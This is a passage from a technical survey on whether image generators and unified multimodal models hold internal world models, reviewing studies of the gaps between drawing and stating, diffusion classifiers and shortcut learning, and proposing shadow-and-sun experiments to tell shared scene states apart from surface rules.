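| SenseNova-U1 | 61.1 | 20.0 |
| GLM-Omni | 54.0 | 14.6 |
| Bagel | 31.4 | 8.9 |
| Random guessing | – | 16.0 |

SenseNova-U1 drew the right number 88 per cent of the time and stated it 0 per cent of the time. On shapes, it scored 98 per cent in images and 20 per cent in words, which is no better than guessing. Its answers did show a little knowledge of size. When asked which of two things was larger, it was right 68 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50.

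The information about the jersey must be somewhere in the network, since the prompt does not contain it. But the drawing test reused prompts from training, so the network may have reproduced pictures from that training.

Li, Hong and colleagues then taught the models to answer questions about half of the invented people and things, and tested them on the other half. SenseNova-U1 improved on shapes and sizes, but all three models still scored 0 per cent on numbers and written text. Training examples that combined drawing, looking at the result and answering in a single response worked better on average than questions and answers alone. At least some of the knowledge was therefore present before the models could express it in words. *Modal Aphasia* (2025), whose title means an inability to put into words what one can draw, reports the same kind of failure in commercial models and does not attribute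 it to any single architecture or training choice.

### Where an answer gets lost before the picture

In the opposite failure, a model works out the right answer but doesn't draw it. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *GIR-Bench*, collected 300 animals, plants and places and wrote prompts that described each one without naming it. For example, the prompt for "Charging Bull" described a sculpture that Arturo Di Modica cast in 1989 and that stands near New York's stock exchange. Every model drew these subjects less accurately from descriptions than from names. Yet the unified models could identify most of the same subjects in photographs, and Bagel was right 93.7 per cent of the time.

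Li, Li and colleagues propose three causes:

- The reasoning takes place in the language part of the model, and the image part, which training has optimised for visual quality, does not receive the result or does not follow it.
- Many unified models connect the two parts through a narrow interface that compresses the language part's state into a few vectors, so details get lost.
- Training data mostly pairs finished captions with finished pictures. It rarely shows the intermediate steps by which someone plans a picture and then draws it.

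One of their examples supports the first cause. From a description of a famous speech, Bagel correctly inferred the words "I Have a Dream" and wrote them into a longer prompt for itself, but left them out of the picture. When Li, Li and colleagues gave it the longer prompt as a new request, it drew the words. The narrow interface cannot explain every case, because SenseNova-U1 has no separately pretrained visual encoder or autoencoder and still could not state what it drew. The lack of planning examples is the least tested explanation, although it fits Li, Hong and colleagues' finding that combined examples helped.

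Writing out its reasoning helps a model with some drawing tasks. For prompts such as "ducks and dogs, 4 animals, 10 legs" (three ducks and a dog), Bagel drew the right number of each animal 5.7 per cent of the time without written reasoning and 24.9 per cent with it. When the image had to include text that Bagel had to infer, written reasoning lowered its score from 0.163 to 0.120. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) found that new knowledge taught to the part of a model that answers questions did not transfer easily to the images it drew, and that written reasoning helped.

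### Using the generator's features to answer questions

In *What Generation Knows* (October 2026), Ru, Lian and colleagues tried to give the part of a model that answers questions direct access to information from the part that draws. Many unified models compute two sets of features for each picture, one for answering and one for drawing. Ru, Lian and colleagues compared the two sets in six models, using 2,084 pairs of pictures that differed in one small respect, such as the colour or position of an object. As a control, they altered the same region by the same amount without changing what the picture showed. On average, 28 per cent of the differences produced a strong response only in the drawing features, and 2.5 per cent only in the answering features.

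They then compressed the drawing features into 256 vectors and gave the language part access to these while it generated answers. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, this raised the average score on five tests by 3.6 to 6.0 points, depending on the model. Bagel's score on V*Bench, a test of small visual details, rose from 39.3 to 47.1 per cent.

For Bagel, the features used for drawing came from the autoencoder, not the denoising network. The gain therefore shows that the part of the model that answers questions had been missing visual detail, but not that learning to generate pictures had produced knowledge of scenes.

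Evidence is mixed on whether learning to generate pictures makes a model better at answering questions. *UMM-JEPA* (2026) summarises controlled studies in which training on questions improved pictures, but training on pictures did not consistently improve answers. *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) found that the effect of joint training depends on the architecture. Joint training improved answers and worsened pictures in a model that used the same weights for words and images, but did the reverse in a model with separate weights for each.

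### A diffusion model as a classifier

It is also possible to question an ordinary diffusion model that cannot produce words. Suppose a photograph shows a dog to the left of a bench. The experimenter mixes noise into it and has the network estimate that noise twice, once with the caption "a dog left of a bench" and once with "a dog right of a bench". A correct caption should help the network to separate picture from noise, so the caption with the smaller error counts as the model's answer:

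E(c) = average of ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, c)‖² over noise levels t and draws of noise ε

Here c is the caption, and each caption gets the same noise. The method needs no extra training and uses the calculation the network learned for drawing.

Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply*, tested three versions of Stable Diffusion on 33 tasks. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium judged positions better than the CLIP models did, but CLIP was usually better at recognising objects and counting. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium also judged positions better than its drawings would suggest, since it placed objects correctly in only 113 of 400 generated pictures.

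The models were good at classifying pictures they had generated themselves. Across tasks and versions, accuracy at drawing and accuracy at classifying had a correlation of 0.77. Classification accuracy fell sharply on pictures from other versions of Stable Diffusion, by up to 38 per cent for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium on pictures of two objects. A change of visual style should matter less than this if the network compared captions with a general representation of the scene.

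Part of the problem was how Jeong, Uselis and colleagues combined the errors. With light noise, the network largely ignores the caption, and with very heavy noise, little of the original picture is left to judge. They therefore used 5 per cent of the data to learn how much to weight each noise level. On a task of matching attributes to objects in simple rendered scenes, this raised Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's accuracy from 63 to 98 per cent without changing the network, so the low first score had come mostly from a poor way of extracting the answer.

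*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) reports another such weakness. It compares Stable Diffusion 2 with an OpenCLIP model that uses the same text encoder. The diffusion classifier less often assigned one object's colour or shape to another, but it depended more on size. It rejected the wrong caption 95 per cent of the time when that caption changed the largest object, but only 59 per cent of the time when it changed a smaller one. OpenCLIP's accuracy fell less, from 99.7 to 77 per cent. The diffusion classifier sums its error over the whole picture, so a large unchanged object can outweigh a small changed one. For the same reason, it might miss a wrong caption about a thin shadow even if the network had encoded the direction of the light.

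### Must a world model serve more than one ability?

Wang, Chen and colleagues conclude from GapEval that current models are unified only on the surface. One could go further and argue that a generator that can use its knowledge of scenes only for drawing has no world model. A fact such as "the table is in front of the chair" is true of the scene whatever the task, so a system that represented it should be able to use it to draw the overlap, answer a question and plan a path around the table. If the information affects only the drawing, it may be simpler to describe it as a rule for arranging pixels. This argument fits Craik's idea of a model as something used to try out alternatives.

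An internal state can represent a scene even if the model uses it only for drawing. Many touch-typists cannot recite the letters on the bottom row of a keyboard, yet they can type those letters in words they have never typed before. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition does not require a second ability, such as describing the scene. Requiring verbal answers would also exclude Stable Diffusion automatically, because it cannot give them.

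A typist who can't recite the keyboard layout might rely on a map of the keyboard or on a separate habit for each letter, so the example shows only that such a case is possible. The demand for several uses is partly reasonable, but drawing itself involves several uses. A generator that fully used a chair's distance to determine its size, overlaps and blur would have something more general than a rule for overlaps, even if it could never name the nearer object. It might also output the distances as a picture, as Vision Banana does.

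A failure to describe a scene can mean different things depending on its cause. Suppose a unified model draws the pole's shadow correctly but says in words that the sun is on the wrong side. It may have no internal value for the sun's position and have drawn the shadow from surface statistics, in which case the failure counts against a world model. Or the network may contain the value but the question fails to retrieve it, as with the number on Arvenbrock's jersey. Better questions or a little training on other examples might then retrieve it. Or one module may have the value and another may be able to use it, but the link between them is too weak to pass it on. Passing the information across explicitly should then solve the problem, as it did with "I Have a Dream".

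Inaccessible knowledge and a weak link are both compatible with a world model in the part that draws. A correct description with a wrong drawing is weaker evidence for one, because the language part may have learned the fact from text alone. Most of the evidence concerns names, numbers and quotations, which a network can store without representing space. Li, Hong and colleagues came closest to testing scene structure with a set of invented facts about where things are in relation to each other. Bagel and SenseNova-U1 could not draw or state any of these facts, while GLM-Omni drew 62 per cent of them correctly but stated none.

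## Tests that would separate a world model from surface statistics

A generator could draw the pole's shadow correctly in several ways. Under the shared scene state hypothesis, it computes the sun's position once and uses that value for everything that depends on it, including the shadow's length and direction, the bright side of the pole and the glint in a puddle. Alternatively, it might have a separate rule of thumb for each cue, such as "a disc near the top of the frame goes with short shadows". Kamb and Ganguli's patch mosaic is an exact version of this second hypothesis, and it predicted the images of convolutional networks much better than those of a network with attention. The generator might also mix the two, sharing a value among some cues, or in some kinds of scene, and using separate rules elsewhere.

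Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) draw a similar contrast in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. They call a representation unified if the network has a single mechanism for each ability, and factored if separate abilities do not interfere with each other. The opposite is a fractured, entangled representation. It contains disconnected copies of the same ability, each used in different contexts, and separate abilities interfere with each other, so altering the hair colour in a portrait might also alter the foliage behind it.

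Kumar and colleagues compared small networks that each draw a single picture by taking a pixel's coordinates and outputting its colour. One that draws a skull came from Picbreeder, an open-ended search that evolved networks without aiming at a fixed target. They trained another network to draw the same skull by gradient descent, the usual method. The evolved network was close to unified and factored, while the trained one was fractured and entangled. When they varied the weights, the evolved networks were far better at changing one underlying concept at a time. These networks are far simpler than Stable Diffusion, but they show that the same output can come from both kinds of internal organisation. A follow-up, *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), adds a term to the training loss that encourages regular internal patterns like those in Picbreeder's networks. If this worked in an image generator, researchers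 would have a known positive case for checking their tests.

### Why accuracy on familiar scenes cannot decide

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example of high accuracy without a world model. Two players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full. A move is illegal only if its column is already full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions. The paper also proves that a program whose predictions were exactly right in every position would have recovered the rules, but near-perfect accuracy does not imply a nearly correct model of the board.

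Realism scores are even less informative. Han and colleagues showed that a generator can have a perfect FID and still break a rule. Accuracy on scenes like those in the training set has the same weakness as the disc game, because a shared state and a good set of separate rules produce nearly the same pixels on those scenes. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two representations can be equivalent on all observed data and still differ when someone intervenes. A useful test therefore needs a case in which the hypotheses predict different pictures.

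### A lesson from models that judge pictures

A test with altered scenes can still mislead if the experimenter always alters them in the same way. Esfahani, Salem and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?* They rendered each of 500 scenes once correctly and once with each of ten physical violations, producing 5,500 images. The violations included missing shadows, shadows in the wrong direction, floating objects and mirrors that reflected the wrong object. They then fine-tuned vision-language models on 300 of the scenes to name the violation in a picture.

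The table shows results for one of these models, LLaVA-1.5-7B. The category score averages the model's success over eleven labels (ten violations and "clean"), counting both missed cases and false alarms. The other score measures only how well the model tells whether a picture contains a violation.

| Test pictures | Category score | Violation or not |
|---|---|---|
| New scenes of the same kind | 64.0 | 94.8 |
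| New shapes, materials and lighting | 52.4 | 86.7 |
| Familiar appearance, violations made in a new way | 40.8 | 77.9 |

Experimenters can make a shadow point the wrong way by moving the light or by pasting in a shadow rendered under a different light. Training included only one method for each violation, and the last test used the other. The pictures otherwise resembled the training pictures, and Esfahani and colleagues matched the size of the altered areas, so the model must have relied partly on traces of the method. Some of the drop may have another cause, since people might also find the last kind of test harder, but they report a human score (82.0) only for the first kind.

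LLaVA judges pictures but does not generate them, so these scores are not evidence about what a generator represents. But the same precaution applies to experiments on generators. An experiment that changes a network's internal representation of the sun's height should use at least two methods, such as moving the activations along a probe's direction and copying activations from another picture. A result that holds for only one method may be an artefact of that method.

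### Changing one variable and checking several cues

If a network has a shared scene state, changing one internal value should change every cue that depends on it, each by the right amount. Suppose the sun hangs 3 units above level ground between two poles. The length of a pole's shadow is the pole's horizontal distance from the sun times its height, divided by the sun's height above its top. The right pole is 1 unit high and 4 units away, so its shadow is 4 × 1 / 2 = 2 units long. The left pole is 2 units high and 3 units away, so its shadow is 3 × 2 / 1 = 6 units long. If the sun rises to 5 units, the right shadow shrinks to half its length, 4 × 1 / 4 = 1 unit, and the left shadow shrinks to a third of its length, 3 × 2 / 3 = 2 units.

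The experiment would have four steps:

1. Train a probe for the sun's height on pictures in which nothing casts a shadow, so that the probe cannot pick up shadow length instead.
2. Generate the scene with the two poles, and change the activations along the probe's direction.
3. Measure the height of the sun's disc and the lengths of both shadows.
4. Calculate the sun's height from each shadow. A shadow of length a on the right implies a height of 1 + 4/a, and one of length b on the left implies 2 + 6/b.

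| Case | Right shadow | Left shadow | Heights implied by the shadows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 2 | 6 | 3 and 3 |
| Shared state, sun raised to 5 | 1 | 2 | 5 and 5 |
| Separate rule that halves all shadows | 1 | 3 | 5 and 4 |
| Separate rule that moves only the disc | 2 | 6 | 3 and 3, with the disc at 5 |

The experimenter does not need to know how strong the change should be. If the change raises the sun only to 4, a network with a shared state will draw shadows of 1.33 and 3, and the implied heights will still agree. In a mixture, only some cues would agree. For example, the disc and both shadows might match while the sun's reflection in a puddle stays where it was.

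One control is to make an equally strong change along a direction for something unrelated, such as the colour of the ground. Another is to repeat the original change under an overcast sky. If sharp shadows then appear, the direction controls the drawing of shadows, not the position of the sun.

The network could also pass this test by adjusting the shadows to match a sun that an earlier denoising step has already raised, since each step receives the latent produced by the one before. To rule this out, one should measure the cues in the edited step's own estimate of the finished picture, x̂₀. This estimate is blurry at early steps, but shadows that shrink by half or more may still be measurable.

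Earlier interventions on large generators, such as those on distance and reflections, mostly measured one effect at a time. Kumar and colleagues came closer to this design by changing weights and showing the effect on the whole picture, though only in networks that each draw a single image.

### Training where a shortcut and the rule agree

Another approach is to build a shortcut into the training pictures and then test the network on pictures where the shortcut fails. Suppose the pole is always 1 unit high and the sun is always 4 units away horizontally. In most training pictures, the sky is red when the sun is 1 unit above the pole's top and blue when it is 4 units above. The shadow is 4 units long in the first case and 1 unit long in the second, so a network could get the length right from either the sun's height or the sky's color.

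The experimenter then gives the network a picture with a red sky and a high sun, leaving the ground blank for it to fill in. The network will draw a shadow of length 1 if it follows the sun's height and length 4 if it follows the sky. If it uses both, it could draw 1 in some pictures and 4 in others, or about 2.5 in all of them. The average could be the same in both cases, so the experimenter should report the individual lengths.

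If sky colour and sun agreed in every training picture, nothing in the data would favour either, and the test would show only which cue is easier for the network to learn. If they disagree in perhaps one picture in twenty, the network can learn which one determines the shadow. A second network, trained with random sky colours, is the control. If it also gets the shadow wrong, the rule was too hard for the network to learn, and the sky colour did not cause the error.

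*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) applied this control to classifiers, training small networks to name shapes whose texture usually predicted the answer. After ordinary training, a convolutional network was right on 89.4 per cent of pictures in which shape and texture matched, but on only 5.6 per cent in which they conflicted. A network of the same kind that first saw shapes with random textures scored 87.7 and 81.2 per cent. The two networks were about equally accurate on the matching pictures, although the first relied on texture and the second mostly on shape.

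In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of test on diffusion transformers they had trained from scratch on simulated videos of moving shapes. In one experiment, all the balls in the training videos were red and all the squares were blue. The network then had to continue videos whose first frames showed a blue ball or a red square. In all 1,400 test cases, the object changed shape to match its colour, so a blue ball turned into a square. The network followed the link between colour and shape in its training data, even though real objects keep their shape as they move. When colour conflicted with size, size changed in all 202 cases.

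Another experiment tested whether networks had learned an exact rule, that a ball moving at constant speed keeps that speed. Within the range of training speeds, the largest network trained on the most data had an average error of 0.012, close to the 0.010 from the measuring method alone. Outside that range, the error was 0.427, and neither larger networks nor more videos reliably reduced it. When training included only slow and fast balls, balls that started at intermediate speeds in the generated videos sped up or slowed down to resemble the training examples. The network interpolated correctly once the gap between the training speeds was narrow enough.

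Kang and colleagues conclude that the networks copied the nearest training example instead of learning general laws. But the networks were better at combining familiar parts. In scenes with several objects, the share of implausible videos for new combinations of objects fell from 67 to 10 per cent as the number of combinations in training rose from 6 to 60. The networks therefore seem to do more than copy whole scenes. An implausible video also doesn't prove that the network lacks the relevant physical information. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) found that a video generator's activations can be used to tell whether a motion is plausible, even when the generator's own output breaks the same physical law.

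Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) also provide a clear success. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, they trained a small diffusion transformer to add numbers represented by pictures of handwritten letters. The letters A to W stood for the numbers 0 to 22. Given pictures of two letters, the network had to draw the letter for their sum, starting again from 0 after 22. For example, U and F stand for 20 and 5, which add up to 25. This wraps around to 2, so the answer is C. Each pair left out of training was also left out in reverse order, so the network could not rely on having seen the same letters swapped. With 256 handwritten versions of each letter, the network drew the right answer for 94 per cent of the pairs it had never seen.

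Kim and colleagues could also see how it worked in a simpler version with one picture per letter. The network represented each number as a position on a circle and combined the two numbers a and b by the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

together with the matching one for the sine, at four values of w. This is one mechanism for all pairs, as the hypothesis of a shared state would predict. In the version with varied handwriting, the network did the arithmetic early in sampling. When Kim and colleagues replaced the emerging answer with a wrong letter, the network could often correct it at first, but never from step 20 of 50 onwards.

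Diffusion training can therefore find an exact rule, at least when there are only 23 possible answers. The loss also penalises a wrong letter far more than a slightly wrong shadow. All 23 numbers appeared in training, so the task did not require extending the rule to a new range. With varied handwriting, the original one-layer network failed even when Kim and colleagues made it wider, and succeeded only after they added a processing stage before the attention. One network's failure is therefore weak evidence that diffusion models in general cannot learn a rule.

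### Describing one scene in two ways

Vafa, Chen and colleagues devised a test that needs only a model's outputs. It checks whether the model allows the same onward routes after two routes that end at the same intersection, and different onward routes after two that end at different intersections. They trained transformers on directions from taxi rides in Manhattan, such as "east, north, north". The transformers chose a valid next turn nearly 100 per cent of the time and usually found the shortest route, but they did poorly on this test. The street map reconstructed from their routes contained streets that could not exist, and their route planning failed when they had to take detours. The inductive bias probe checks the same two properties in fine-tuned copies of a model.

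For an image editor, the two "routes" can be two pictures that imply the same state. Suppose one photograph shows a pole 1 unit high with a shadow 2 units long, and another shows a post 3 units high with a shadow 6 units long. If the sun casts both shadows on level ground, the light comes in at the same angle in both pictures. The experimenter asks the editor to add a pole 1.5 units high to each. An editor that works out the angle will draw a shadow 3 units long both times, while one that copies the length of the existing shadow will draw 2 units in the first picture and 6 in the second. An editor that mixes the two methods might get the length right beside a thin pole but not beside a building.

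A third photograph, with a pole 1 high and a shadow 1 long, tests whether the editor distinguishes between states. The new shadow should be 1.5 long. Without this case, an editor that always drew a shadow twice as long as the object would pass.

The same request can produce different pictures from different starting noise, so the test needs many pictures in each group. The difference between the two groups should be no larger than the difference between two batches made from the same photograph. The choice of follow-up request also matters because two scenes can look alike until someone adds an object or moves the camera, just as two boards in the disc game can allow the same moves for hundreds of turns.

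*MetaLogic* (2025) applies the idea to prompts. It gives a text-to-image model two logically equivalent prompts and compares the pictures with each other, so it needs no correct picture as a reference. It reports that models often produce inconsistent pictures when only the wording changes. The fault is hard to locate, because the text encoder may have turned the two prompts into different vectors before the image network received them. Wu and Huang's ImageTime offers a way to check this, since it can specify the first stage of an action in words or with a reference picture. If a generator continued the action differently in the two cases from the same starting scene, the experimenter could vary the words and the picture separately.

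### Removing a variable

An experimenter can also erase a variable and see what goes wrong. If the network uses a shared value for the direction of the light, erasing that value should affect shadows, shading and highlights together. Shadows would still appear, but they would no longer fall on the side away from the light. Outlines, perspective and overlap between objects should stay the same. If the network uses separate rules instead, removing one would spoil the shadows but leave the shading intact, or change nothing visible because another rule produces the same effect. If it combines a shared value with separate rules, erasing the shared value would affect only some of the cues that depend on the light.

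Kumar and colleagues' account of fractured representations predicts that if the network has one mechanism for streets and another for rooms, erasing the light direction found in street scenes should not harm its images of lamplit rooms. The experimenter should therefore find the variable in one kind of scene and test the effect of removing it in others.

Damage alone can look like a selective failure, because a thin shadow is easier to spoil than the outline of a house. The best control is to erase a second variable, such as distance, in the same way, which should disrupt relative size and overlap but leave the shadows correct. If erasing either variable spoils shadows first, the result reflects the fragility of shadows more than the role of light. Later layers may recompute the erased variable, as in Sanghavi's experiment, so experimenters should also erase it at every layer and denoising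 step, then train a fresh probe to check that it is gone.

### Misread prompts, planners and weak judges

Any test that relies on a prompt can fail because the generator misread the prompt. *ESPLoRA* (2025), a project on spatial prompts, found that models took "a painting on the right of" to mean "a painting of" and rendered the whole scene as a painting. Prompts with several requirements also fail more often. *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (2025) compares the observed success rate on such prompts with the product of the success rates for each requirement alone. If a model gets counts right 80 per cent of the time, positions 70 per cent and negation 50 per cent, it should satisfy all three in 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 28 per cent of pictures, provided the errors are independent. Only a lower rate shows that the requirements interfere with each other.

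Text prompts are a particular problem for tests that set a shortcut against a rule, because *Image Generation from Contextually-Contradictory Prompts* (2025) shows that diffusion models often fail on prompts that combine things seldom seen together. If a prompt asks for "a red sky and a high sun" and the model draws a low sun, a long shadow may be correct for the sun it drew. Supplying the sun and sky as part of the picture avoids this problem.

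A generator can also pass a test because the prompt describes the result. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that an apple in a generated video may fall only because the prompt included the fall. A language model that rewrites the prompt can add such hints without the user's knowledge. The experimenter should therefore run the image network without that language model, or at least record the exact text the network receives, and should measure quantities that are hard to put into words, such as the position of a shadow's edge.

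The method used to judge the pictures can be the weakest part of the test. Before fine-tuning, LLaVA-1.5-7B labelled only 2.0 per cent of Esfahani and colleagues' correct pictures as correct. Its overall accuracy was still 88.4 per cent because ten of every eleven pictures contained a violation, so labelling every picture faulty would have scored 90.9 per cent. For simple scenes, a program that measures lengths and angles is safer than a vision-language model.

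### Using the generator's own error

A test can avoid prompts and judges by giving a generator two finished pictures, one correct and one faulty, and comparing how well it removes noise from each. In *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?*, Fukiage (2026) did this with 25 open image and video generators. The test pictures included 96 rendered scenes each for shadows, reflections and the direction of light. To make a faulty shadow, Fukiage mirrored the floor and left the objects in place, so the picture kept nearly the same colours and edges. The score is the generator's error on the faulty picture minus its error on the correct one.

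The best generators' error rose clearly when the shadow under a teapot was mirrored, a mismatch that the spout and handle make obvious. It rose less for objects without such landmarks, and people who rated how natural the pictures looked were also more tolerant of those. People objected strongly to reflections of the wrong colour, but these raised the generators' error only slightly. Fukiage suggests that the generators, much like people, rely on visual correspondences between an object and its shadow and do not detect physical violations as such. This favours separate rules or a mixture over a complete shared state. However, the error also rose on the objects above the altered floor, so the generators were relating different parts of the scene.

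The error also depends on how complicated a picture is, and deleting a shadow can lower it even though the scene becomes wrong. A test of shadow length must therefore cancel the cost of the shadow itself. With the pole 1 high and the sun 4 away, four pictures are enough:

score = error(sun at 2, shadow 1) + error(sun at 4, shadow 2) − error(sun at 2, shadow 2) − error(sun at 4, shadow 1)

Here the sun's height is measured from the top of the pole. The first two pictures are wrong and the last two are right. Each height and each length appears once in the wrong pair and once in the right pair, so their separate effects on the score cancel if those effects add up. A positive score means the generator relates the length to the sun's height. To test the exact rule, one would replace the wrong lengths with values closer to the right ones, such as 1.8 and 1.1, and see when the score falls to zero.

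### Which tests need open weights

Experimenters can change or remove an internal variable only in open models. In practice, comparing errors also requires an open model, because commercial image services do not normally provide the network's noise estimates. Training with a built-in shortcut does not require released weights, since experimenters train the network themselves, but it shows what one architecture learns from a chosen set of pictures, not what FLUX or GPT-Image-2 learned from theirs. Experimenters can give a closed system pictures with conflicting cues, but they cannot tell which shortcuts it could have learned without seeing its training data.

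The test with two descriptions of one scene needs only outputs, so it also works on closed editors. But if a closed editor passes, the consistency may come from a planner rather than the image network.
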